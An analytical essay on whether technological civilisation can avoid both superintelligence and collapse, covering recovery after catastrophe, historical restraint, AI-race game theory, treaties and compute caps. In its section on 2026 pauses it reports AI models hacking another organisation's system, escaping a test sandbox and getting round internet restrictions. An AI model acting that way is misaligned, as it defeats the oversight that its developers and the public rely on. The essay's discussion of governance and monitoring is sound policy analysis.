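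In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez considered catastrophes that killed 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people. The first left infrastructure standing, while the other two destroyed much of it and disrupted the climate. Even the worst would leave about 800,000 survivors. She judged extinction within about a generation unlikely in all three cases, though more likely as the death toll rose.

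The number of separate groups explains much of this. Suppose the 800,000 survivors were scattered in 1,000 communities, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance that all of them died out would be about 1 in 23,000. But their fates might not be independent, because a single cause, such as a decade without summers, could strike every community at once. If there were a 5% chance of a winter that nobody could survive, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many communities there were.

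People could also survive a catastrophe without being able to rebuild a chip factory. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that civilisation would very probably recover even if 99% of people died, leaving about 80 million. Survivors would have tools, crops, books and the knowledge that modern technology is possible. He cites Hiroshima, which people rebuilt surprisingly quickly after the atomic bomb, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the city had help from the rest of Japan and beyond.

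MacAskill's main worry is coal, because the first industrial societies relied on deposits that were easy to reach, and people have since burned much of them. Farming began independently in several places, so survivors who lost it would probably get it back. But the Industrial Revolution happened only once, so it is hard to say how likely a repeat would be, with or without coal. Survivors could use charcoal, hydropower or salvaged solar panels, though no society has industrialised that way from the start.

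These are careful judgements about something that has never happened, and their probabilities are estimates rather than measurements. They support the fairly weak conclusion that a collapse with many survivors would more likely delay advanced technology than end it. The delay could be very long. It took about 250 years to get from the early Industrial Revolution to today's AI, and about 10,000 years to get there from the first farmers.

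### Why collapse would not repeat forever

Civilisation might collapse and be rebuilt repeatedly. Bostrom objected that this cycle could continue forever only if its cause brought down every advanced civilisation without ever killing everyone. Bad luck or bad government couldn't be that cause, because some civilisation would eventually have better luck or a better government.

One thing that could end progress without anyone deciding to stop it is a weapon that every advanced society discovers shortly before superintelligence, such as a cheap way to make deadly viruses. But some societies would discover defences first or restrict the weapon in time, and a virus might eventually kill everyone.

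Suppose each cycle of collapse and recovery has a 1% chance of ending in extinction and a 4% chance of producing a civilisation that never collapses again. The chance that the cycles are still going after 100 of them is about 0.6%. When they do end, there is an 80% chance that they end in lasting recovery rather than extinction. The true chances could be quite different, but as with a deliberate halt, the cycles will eventually end unless the chance of ending shrinks fast enough from one cycle to the next.

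They might shrink, most obviously because each civilisation uses up coal and rich ores. But a world that had run out of these would probably stay poor and no longer develop far enough to collapse. The cycle would still end, with civilisation permanently at a low level of development.

### The chip supply chain

AI depends on a chip industry that would be far easier to wreck than civilisation. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of those chips, largely in Taiwan. A war or a major earthquake in Taiwan could halt most of the supply while the rest of the world continued to function.

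If the supply of new chips stopped, existing chips would keep working and software research could continue. But when the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, chips less than a year old make up about 60% of it, so the loss would have an immediate effect. The leading AI companies could then expand only by buying compute from everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that three of them hold 20–30% of the total, so buying all the rest would let them grow three- to fivefold in total, about as much as they are used to growing in a single year.

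Epoch AI estimates that significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. Replacing the factories and their suppliers would take much longer, perhaps a decade or more. If a ten-year stop counts, Harris overstates what it would take to stop AI progress. But losing the factories and suppliers would not stop it permanently, because the engineers, the designs and the demand would remain.

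This is a problem for the two-outcome claim, because most of the collapses people worry about may be temporary. A nuclear war or a pandemic that left tens of millions alive would then only interrupt progress, and the only remaining outcomes would be superintelligence and something close to extinction. Defenders of the claim could reply that recovery might fail, because there is too little coal or for some reason nobody has thought of, and that people could remain farmers for as long as the species survives. They may be right, but then the claim depends on the least certain part of the research on recovery.

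Bostrom's account also allows the cycle of collapse and rebuilding to end in extinction, a radical change in the human condition, or a stable, sustainable global civilisation. The two-outcome claim omits the last of these. People who rebuilt after a collapse would still have to make the same choice about superintelligence as people do now.

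## Whether people could choose to stop

The obstacles Bostrom lists to a deliberate plateau amount to four requirements. Enough people would have to become unwilling to go on, their decision would have to take effect everywhere, it would have to last, and they would have to achieve all this without transforming the human condition in the process.

A halt on superintelligence couldn't begin without answers to the first two questions. Past decisions to hold back other technologies offer some evidence on both. The answers to the last two questions depend on what kind of world would maintain the halt.

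### How people become unwilling

The momentum of research may be weaker than it looks. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria from growing, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) takes such delays as a sign that economic forces drive technology less strongly than people assume.

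Penicillin was neglected, though, so nobody had to resist a strong desire for it. Companies and governments already know what they want from AI. A better comparison is a technology that somebody wanted but gave up. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it, because it would harm other people.

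Some of this resistance comes from how institutions assign blame. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that regulators take the blame if they approve something that goes badly, but get little credit if it goes well. Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

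Scientists can also make a subject taboo. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might prevent $1–10 trillion of climate damage a year for a thousandth of that amount, yet climate scientists and activists blocked most research into it. In 2006 the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, and within two years the number of papers on the subject had risen more than twentyfold. Even a powerful taboo like this can depend on a few respected people. It is probably too late to create one in AI, because many thousands of researchers have already built careers in the field.

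Accidents can change minds more quickly. Opponents of nuclear power still cite the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and AI had much smaller accidents in the summer of 2026. Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system during a test. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that US lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill after this incident and others at Anthropic and OpenAI. Such a bill falls far short of giving up superintelligence, but restrictions on nuclear power also began with limited demands for safety.

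*Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the main obstacle to stopping AI is that people don't yet understand the danger. It notes that every US state licenses hairdressers, as evidence that governments are willing to regulate. That example supports the case for a halt less than it seems to, because licensing usually controls who does something and how, whereas a halt would have to prevent anyone from doing it.

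### Five technologies that people held back

| Technology | Restraint | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Many countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, and a non-binding UN declaration called for bans in 2005 | No confirmed birth of a cloned person |
| Biological weapons | The US gave up its weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them took effect in 1975 | The Soviet Union secretly continued, as Russia admitted in 1992 |
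| Nuclear weapons | The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 | Nine countries have them |
| Nuclear power | A Californian utility cancelled its Bodega Bay plant in 1964, Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants | Slower growth in some countries, while others kept building |
| Supersonic passenger flight | Congress stopped funding an American airliner in 1971, and the US banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 | Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003, and the US president ordered an end to the ban in 2025 |

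Human cloning is the clearest example of successful restraint, but it may not have been very tempting. Grace guesses that it has substantial economic value, and she is struck that countries barely pursue it even though it could make them more competitive. But most attempts to clone animals fail, and a government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait more than twenty years for the results, whereas AI pays its developers much sooner.

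Cloning is better evidence that countries with very different cultures can adopt the same rule without a binding agreement. They have also done this for the related practice of editing babies' genes. After the scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited babies' genes in China, a Chinese court sent him to prison. But nobody stopped him before he broke the rule, and that kind of failure would be much more serious if a single violation could produce a superintelligence.

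Biological weapons had limited appeal, at least to countries that already had nuclear ones, because they act slowly and unpredictably and can infect the side that uses them. Even so, the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran an enormous secret programme. The treaty had no inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. AI Impacts expects a similar difficulty with AI, because a data centre training a new model may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine.

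Nuclear weapons are a stronger case, because governments badly wanted them. The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas writes in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that countries undertook or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built. Many of the others had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, so they gave up less by stopping. The countries furthest ahead also kept their weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but didn't stop the leading countries from improving theirs, and a halt on superintelligence would have to stop the leaders.

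Very few organisations can make advanced AI chips or enriched uranium. But uranium enriched for a bomb has few other uses, while the same chips can run a customer service system or train a frontier model. It is also a reasonably good result that only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but a halt to AI development would have failed completely if that many had superintelligence.

Countries that resisted nuclear power gave up large benefits, but most of these would not have gone to the companies building the plants. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the countries' losses at $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year. Cleaner air would have saved many of those lives, but no electricity company can charge for it. AI companies can charge for most of what their models do, so they have more reason to resist limits.

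Restraint on nuclear power also reinforced itself. At first, each doubling of total capacity made new plants cheaper by a constant fraction, because builders learned from experience. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants, so they learned less and nuclear power stayed expensive. Limits on the sale of AI models could work similarly by reducing the money available for the next model. They would work less well if a company could keep improving its models privately, as it could if AI did most of the research.

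Supersonic passenger flight is the weakest comparison. The ban on supersonic flight over land ruled out many routes, but Concorde's fares were also high, so it is hard to say how much restraint contributed to the end of the service and how much poor economics did.

Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that nobody built. One of his examples is a bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned but never built, which would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint, though many need further study.

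Even a long list of cases of restraint can't show how often restraint works, because it leaves out the dangerous technologies that people went ahead and built. Some of the cases may also have more ordinary explanations. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars after the 1900s to buyers who thought petrol engines were more masculine, but poor batteries could account for much of it.

Maas doesn't expect restraint on AI to be easy. Countries have tended to give up technologies that needed long programmes with no profitable product along the way, that one institution controlled, or that the public disliked. AI has made money at many stages of its development, and several companies are building it. To limit what a halt would take away, the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book proposes letting people keep today's chatbots and allowing some medical AI. Companies would then lose only the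 gains from more capable systems, but they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to obtain those gains.

### The race as a game

Even if most people wanted to stop, each country might continue because it feared another would. The cadets and staff whom Chalmers met at West Point reasoned this way. Whether they were right depends on how dangerous each country thinks superintelligence is.

Suppose two countries each choose whether to build a superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one builds, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. If both build, each gets 1. With no risk of disaster, each country does better by building, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival builds. So both build and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is what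 people usually mean when they call AI an arms race.

Now suppose that whenever anyone builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster that leaves both countries with −10. A country whose rival holds back still gets 3 by holding back too. If it builds, it can expect

4(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 4 − 14*p*.

This is less than 3 when *p* is above 1/14, or about 7%. Above that level, a completely selfish country would rather hold back if its rival does too.

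If the rival builds, the country faces the same risk of disaster whether or not it builds too. Its expected payoff is −10*p* if it holds back and 1 − 11*p* if it builds. Building is better by 1 − *p*, so it remains the best reply unless disaster is certain.

Once *p* is above 1/14, there are therefore two stable outcomes: both countries hold back, or both build. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side wants to hold back but needs assurance that the other will. If *q* is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is the better choice when

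*q* > (1 − *p*)/(13*p*).

| Chance of disaster | Expected result of building alone | Result for each if both build | How sure a country must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | No level of certainty is enough |
| 5% | 3.3 | 0.45 | No level of certainty is enough |
| 10% | 2.6 | −0.1 | 69% |
| 20% | 1.2 | −1.2 | 31% |
| 50% | −3 | −4.5 | 8% |

Verification can solve this problem. If building carries a 10% chance of disaster, a country that is 60% sure its rival will hold back will still build. If inspections make it 80% sure, it will hold back too, even though neither country has become less selfish or more worried about AI.

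Inspections can help even when there is no risk of disaster, if they reveal cheating early enough for the other side to start building too. The cheating country then gets 1 instead of 4. If the chance of being caught in time is *d*, a country that cheats can expect 4 − 3*d*, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping the agreement once *d* is above one-third. A rival that discovers a secret project has months to respond if takeoff lasts a year, but may have no useful response if takeoff lasts a week.

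These numbers are illustrative. If building alone were worth 10 instead of 4, the threshold would rise from 7% to 35%. Assurance is also harder to get with more rivals. A country that is 90% sure that each of five independent rivals will hold back is only 59% sure that all of them will, which is too low at a 10% chance of disaster if the payoffs stay the same.

In the game, each government acts on its own estimate of the risk, and these estimates may differ. A government that puts the chance of disaster at 2% will build even if inspections prove that everyone else has stopped. Bostrom's first two questions are therefore connected, because verification works only between countries that are already worried enough. If safety research reduces the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%, it makes building safer but also turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

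Grace reached a similar result with different numbers. In her version, a country loses one unit by building and takes ten from its rival if it builds alone. If either country builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses ten units. The best move is again to copy the rival. The game becomes an ordinary arms race if the risk is very low, and neither country wants to build if it is very high.

Grace also tried a model with more choices, in which each side divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one example, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival puts all its effort into winning. The other side still does best by working only on safety. It gives up any chance of finishing first, but it gets the rival halfway to full safety, which is worth more.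 Grace thinks her models probably aren't very good, but this one is enough to cast doubt on the rule that a country must race whenever its rival does.

She also argues that if the United States would accept limits on AI but fears that China would ignore them, China is in a strong position to propose that both slow down. Each country races because it fears the other won't stop, and that fear would also make it interested in a credible offer from the other to slow down.

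### The belief that nobody can stop

In an assurance game, pessimism can cause the outcome it predicts. A government convinced that its rivals will build advanced AI has a reason to build it first, which gives those rivals the same reason. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is.

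They trace this belief more to assumptions about history than to technical knowledge of AI. They say that anyone confident that transformative AI is coming must assume that machines can be intelligent in a recognisable way, that historical patterns of change will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. In 1993, Vinge added a fourth idea, that people would do anything to get such an advantage first.

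Their criticism works well against forecasts that extend an exponential curve to a particular date, but less well against Harris, whose argument doesn't depend on exponential growth.

Other critics see the language of inevitability as a way of exercising power. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". Companies say that superintelligence is coming, investors and researchers pursue it, and governments avoid regulation for fear of holding back their own firms. That investment then makes the prediction more likely to come true. He adds that since the mid-twentieth century, people have kept promising human-level AI within a couple of decades.

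The journalist Garrison Lovely made a related case in the Guardian in 2025, arguing that technology results from human choices and that people have shaped the forces behind those choices before. He was replying to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible".

These critics are right that nobody has shown superintelligence to be inevitable. But a company can profit from a true belief, so O'Sullivan's account of who benefits doesn't settle whether superintelligence will arrive. His point about failed predictions is also weaker now, because forecasters in 2026 can cite measurements of rapid progress that earlier forecasters didn't have.

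The case for expecting people to continue developing AI rests on commercial and military incentives. A more capable model can earn money for its owner within months. It may also help a country find weaknesses in an enemy's computers, plan military operations and design weapons. A government that stops gives up these advantages at once. In return, it gets protection from a danger it may doubt, and only if its rivals stop too. Maas describes this as the usual reason people dismiss restraint, and adds that a global ban on such a valuable and fast-moving technology would be hard to negotiate, monitor and enforce.

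*Are technologies inevitable?* gives a more general argument on each side. Enormously many technologies are possible, and chance often decides which get an early lead, so history could have produced different ones. But if only a few designs are useful, inventors may reach the same ones by many routes. They could well reach intelligence this way, since it is useful for nearly everything. A ban on today's methods would then leave other routes open, so a halt would have to restrict the result as well as the method.

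The economic and military pressures make a voluntary halt unlikely under present conditions, but still possible, because they depend on what people believe about the danger and about one another, and those beliefs can change. For example, a country that expected superintelligence to kill its own citizens would have no military reason to build it.

### The stops of 2026

Governments and companies held back AI several times in 2026, although Harris had said there was no brake to pull. On 12 June the US Commerce Department used its existing export-control powers to make Anthropic, a leading developer, withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July, according to an October analysis in Lawfare.

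OpenAI then stopped some of its own work. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on 18 August that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment, and that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards.

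The new rules made later stops easier. Automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation.

A second pause soon followed, from 20 September to 1 October, after an AI agent got round OpenAI's internet restrictions during a training run and reached a public chatbot service. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped letting them use tools. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that by late October the company had decided to give frontier models no internet access during training.

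These stops show that a leading company can interrupt its most valuable research when it is worried enough, and that a government can make a company withdraw a model. Competition therefore does not rule out a short pause. The stops also fit the record of other technologies, in which accidents made people more cautious.

These stops are much weaker evidence about a lasting halt. OpenAI paused to fix particular problems and then continue, so it never had to give up the gains it expected from better models. The order to Anthropic removed two models from use but did not end the research that produces their successors. Each stop applied to one company and did not require its rivals to stop.

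OpenAI's two pauses, which lasted about 25 days in total, were also too short to show what a company loses by stopping. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a company that made no progress for 25 days would have a time horizon about 15% shorter than it would otherwise have had. METR's measurements are far too uncertain to detect a difference that small, and a rival would gain little from it.

A halt on superintelligence would have to continue after the problem that prompted it had been fixed, even when developers thought their next model was safe enough and a competitor seemed close to building its own. Nobody has yet tested whether a company or a country would hold back in those conditions. The first good evidence would be a pause that two rivals both kept, despite real sacrifices, because each could check that the other was keeping it.

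## Proposed worlds short of superintelligence, and whether they could last

An intermediate world is a technologically advanced civilisation that persists without building superintelligence or collapsing. If one could last, the two-outcome claim would be false. A pause that two rivals kept for a year would show that restraint can begin under competition, but it would not show that such a world could last.

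Whether an arrangement to prevent superintelligence lasts depends on the period considered and what goes wrong during it. A treaty could survive 30 years without a violation and then fail the first time a country cheats. Here, an arrangement is stable for *n* years if it would probably still be preventing superintelligence after *n* years despite four pressures: better software and cheaper chips, secret projects, changes of government, and people's desire for what superintelligence might give them. If each pressure independently has a 1% chance of ending the arrangement in any one year, the arrangement has a 67% chance of lasting a decade and less than a 2% chance of lasting a century.

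### Agreements to hold AI back

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps in AI training. This limit is slightly below what developers used for models near the frontier in August 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list.

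The treaty would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 and could finish a run of 10²² operations in about a week, so a run at the upper limit would take them nearly two years. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition could exempt work on medicine or self-driving cars. A country that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, if those failed, direct action to disrupt the project.

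Scher and colleagues think narrower agreements would gain little time. If the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and if only those two countries stopped, somebody else would catch up within a couple of years. They want the halt to continue until governments are confident that they can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats their reason for a halt, which is that superhuman AI built anywhere with present methods would most likely cause a catastrophe. The main objection, which they concede, is that governments are not yet willing to do this and that every year of delay makes the treaty harder to enforce.

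The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a delay to superintelligence, not a permanent halt. In its Plan A scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments postpone it until 2040. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its authors believe people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it.

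*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the plan would work. The two governments take joint control of new chips, track down existing ones and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. Companies keep training models, but only up to a capability limit, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s the countries pause at AI about as able as the top human geniuses. They keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

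Life would still change quickly during this delay. The economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo. He gives the plan a 5–20% chance of happening and, if it does, a roughly 15% chance of ending in catastrophe (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

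*Additional research for Plan A* describes a more specific objection from Davidson. The plan holds back research that could set off an intelligence explosion, but lets the world keep building data centres. Davidson calls the extra chips "dry tinder", because companies could turn all of them to that research as soon as the agreement broke down. Limiting the supply of chips instead would leave fewer to misuse.

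### Tools and services

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre would allow very capable AI but forbid one combination of qualities: autonomy (acting independently), generality (coping with many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). A protein-folding program is intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that waits for instructions may be general and intelligent but has little autonomy. Aguirre thinks people can control systems with one or two of these qualities, but that a system with all three at or above the top human level could replace us.

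Aguirre would enforce the distinction by limiting the compute used to train and run AI, partly through controls built into the chips. Companies whose systems combined all three qualities would be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim would not have to prove negligence. Companies that built more limited tools would have some protection from this liability. He accepts that people may one day choose to build something more powerful, once they know how to do it safely.

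The main difficulty is that autonomy may be easy to add. A company can turn a general and highly intelligent tool into an agent by letting it choose its own next step and giving it access to a computer, as developers already do. A tool that stops to ask for permission is also slower than a rival's agent that doesn't. Aguirre's proposal would have to rely mostly on its limits on compute, so it shares the treaty's weaknesses.

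In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, each with a limited task such as translating, designing circuits or helping to develop new services. He argued that people could get everything they want from AI, including faster AI research, without building an agent that pursues its own long-term goals.

Critics object that many customers want such an agent, because it saves them from dividing up the work and combining the results themselves. The general-purpose agents now on sale support this objection. Drexler's world may also already include superintelligence, since he expected the services together to do more than any human expert could. It counts as intermediate only if superintelligence has to be a single intellect. Even then it might not last long, because services that can develop almost any software could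 presumably help somebody develop a general-purpose agent.

### Deterrence and ordinary institutions

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang suggest that rival countries could restrain one another without trust. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, the others would sabotage it, first with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, by bombing data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter every country from trying. The three call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

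The comparison is weakest on timing. A country deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, when everyone can see what has happened. To stop a rival from building superintelligence, it would have to act beforehand, on uncertain evidence about what is running inside the rival's data centre. The rival might already have a superintelligence if the country waited too long, but acting too soon could start a war over an ordinary product. Chan and colleagues warn that the prospect of a decisive military lead could prompt rivals to take or threaten pre-emptive action. Deterrence also does not stop several countries from advancing at the same pace.

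In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, courts and companies are slow to adopt new methods and to learn where those methods fail. Meanwhile, people would move into jobs supervising AI, and ordinary regulation would deal with accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor see no need for treaties or threats, and they oppose restricting the technology to a few trusted groups, which they think would make society more fragile.

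Slow adoption limits AI's impact much more than it limits AI's capability. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals to adopt AI, and Anthropic has begun to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted part of this. In a late 2025 article written with members of the *AI 2027* team, they agreed that AI much more general than today's would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The world they describe could last if such AI stays far off, but nothing in it would prevent somebody from building superintelligence.

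### How long a compute cap holds

Of these mechanisms, a limit on training compute is the easiest to test with arithmetic. Suppose the largest permitted run is 1,000 times too small to produce superintelligence with today's methods. As methods improve, the gap closes without anyone breaking the limit. If software efficiency is multiplied by *g* each year, the number of years this takes is

*n* = log 1,000 ÷ log *g*.

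Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that efficiency triples each year, which would close the gap in about 6.3 years. If efficiency grew only 1.3-fold a year, closing it would take about 26 years. Nobody knows how large the gap is, so the table includes two other gap sizes.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Gap of 100 | Gap of 1,000 | Gap of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2 years | 3 years | 6 years |
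| Threefold | 4.2 | 6.3 | 12.6 |
| 30% | 18 | 26 | 53 |
| 9% | 53 | 80 | 160 |
| 1% | 463 | 694 | 1,388 |

Making the cap 1,000 times stricter only doubles the time, from 6.3 years to 12.6, while slowing research progress from a threefold gain each year to a 30% gain quadruples the time.

A cap would slow the research somewhat by itself, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments and couldn't use methods that only help at large scale. The 9% row corresponds to the lowest estimate of how much efficiency improves without increases in scale. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement, who would rather restrict the supply of chips than ban research, guesses that this could gain 15 to 30 years. If the gap is 1,000-fold, efficiency would have to improve by about 58% a year to close it in 15 years, or about 26% a year to close it in 30.

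Other developments could make the cap fail sooner. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2. If training efficiency were otherwise improving threefold a year, another discovery of that size would shorten the cap's life by 1.8 years. If it were improving by 30% a year, the same discovery would shorten it by 7.5 years, so the loss is greater when progress is slow and the regime seems safe.

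AI could also do the research. The draft treaty mostly restricts training and lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can substantially automate its own development, governments would have to control the use of models too, which would be more intrusive. In 2025 they thought their agreement would be sufficient if adopted immediately, but that is much less certain with the models of late 2026.

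Inspectors could maintain the gap by lowering the limit every year. But with threefold gains each year, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to 10²¹ after 6.3 years, and 16 H100s could complete that many in less than a day. Eventually the limit would have to cover ordinary people's computers. Lowering it would also require continued political agreement. Under the draft, the head of the coalition's technical body could tighten the limit in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, either the United States or China could veto the change.

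### What limits on research cost

A cap meant to last for decades therefore needs limits on research too. MIRI's draft would forbid work on better methods for training general AI, and on anything that made cheating easier. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this work, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The coalition might later have to extend the ban to approaches other than today's neural networks, especially any that needed few chips.

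Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their proposal and say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. The restrictions would close a large field of science and put its researchers under government scrutiny. It would also be hard to define which research to restrict. They admit that their draft definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to exclude obviously safe things such as spellcheckers. But a narrower definition would encourage researchers to look for a route to superintelligence that it didn't cover.

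Governments would also have to decide who may know about new methods. Plan A requires AI research to be open to the public. In the discussion of the plan, one critic argued that somebody would then probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The critic wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced results. A co-author of the plan replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

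Another participant pointed out a further problem with secrecy. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient method, and either could use it in secret. Secrecy would keep the method from everyone else, but these are the two governments best able to hide a project. Once such a method existed, the agreement would hold only if both governments feared superintelligence enough to refuse to build it even when nobody was watching.

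### Secret projects and changes of government

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips from sales records and data centres' heavy electricity consumption. It calculates that a country with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave it a decisive advantage.

That figure depends heavily on software progress. Suppose a training run would occupy all of a country's chips for two months. On 1.5% of those chips, the run would take about 11 years. If the secret project's efficiency tripled every year, and it could apply each improvement during the run, the run would take 2.3 years. If efficiency grew by 30% a year, it would take 5.2 years. Limits on research therefore protect the agreement from cheats as well as from honest progress, provided that the cheats can't do the forbidden research themselves.

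An AI agreement could end even if nobody cheats, because governments change their minds. Alexander cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let the last one expire in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. If each American president had a 95% chance of keeping an AI agreement, the agreement would have a 28% chance of surviving 25 four-year terms, without counting the chance that another country withdraws. Alexander concludes that governments should get what they want from such an agreement within a decade or two.

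On the other hand, Bostrom (2026) worries in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a temporary pause might never end. He compares the decision to end it to getting into cold water, which a swimmer can keep putting off while fully intending to go in. Each time the pause was due to end, those in charge or their successors might find a reason to extend it a little, so an intermediate world could last a long time without anybody choosing to make it permanent. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent this, but considers it more likely if one country or an international body controlled the timing. MIRI's treaty would create such a body.

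### Enforcement strong enough to last

If software improved until a small group could build superintelligence with a few chips, inspecting data centres would no longer be enough to prevent this. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what a civilisation would have to do about such a technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where white balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

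Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines a world where one needed only some glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have banned nuclear physics, but students would have guessed the secret, employees would have leaked it, and foreign scientists would have found it independently. Before long, anyone who wanted to destroy a city could have done so.

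Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to make countries cooperate when their vital security is at stake. And people have a wide range of motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

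A general defence would require governments to close the first two gaps. To show what this might involve, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings, and officers intervene if somebody seems to be preparing something forbidden. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. A strong global authority would ensure that no country opted out.

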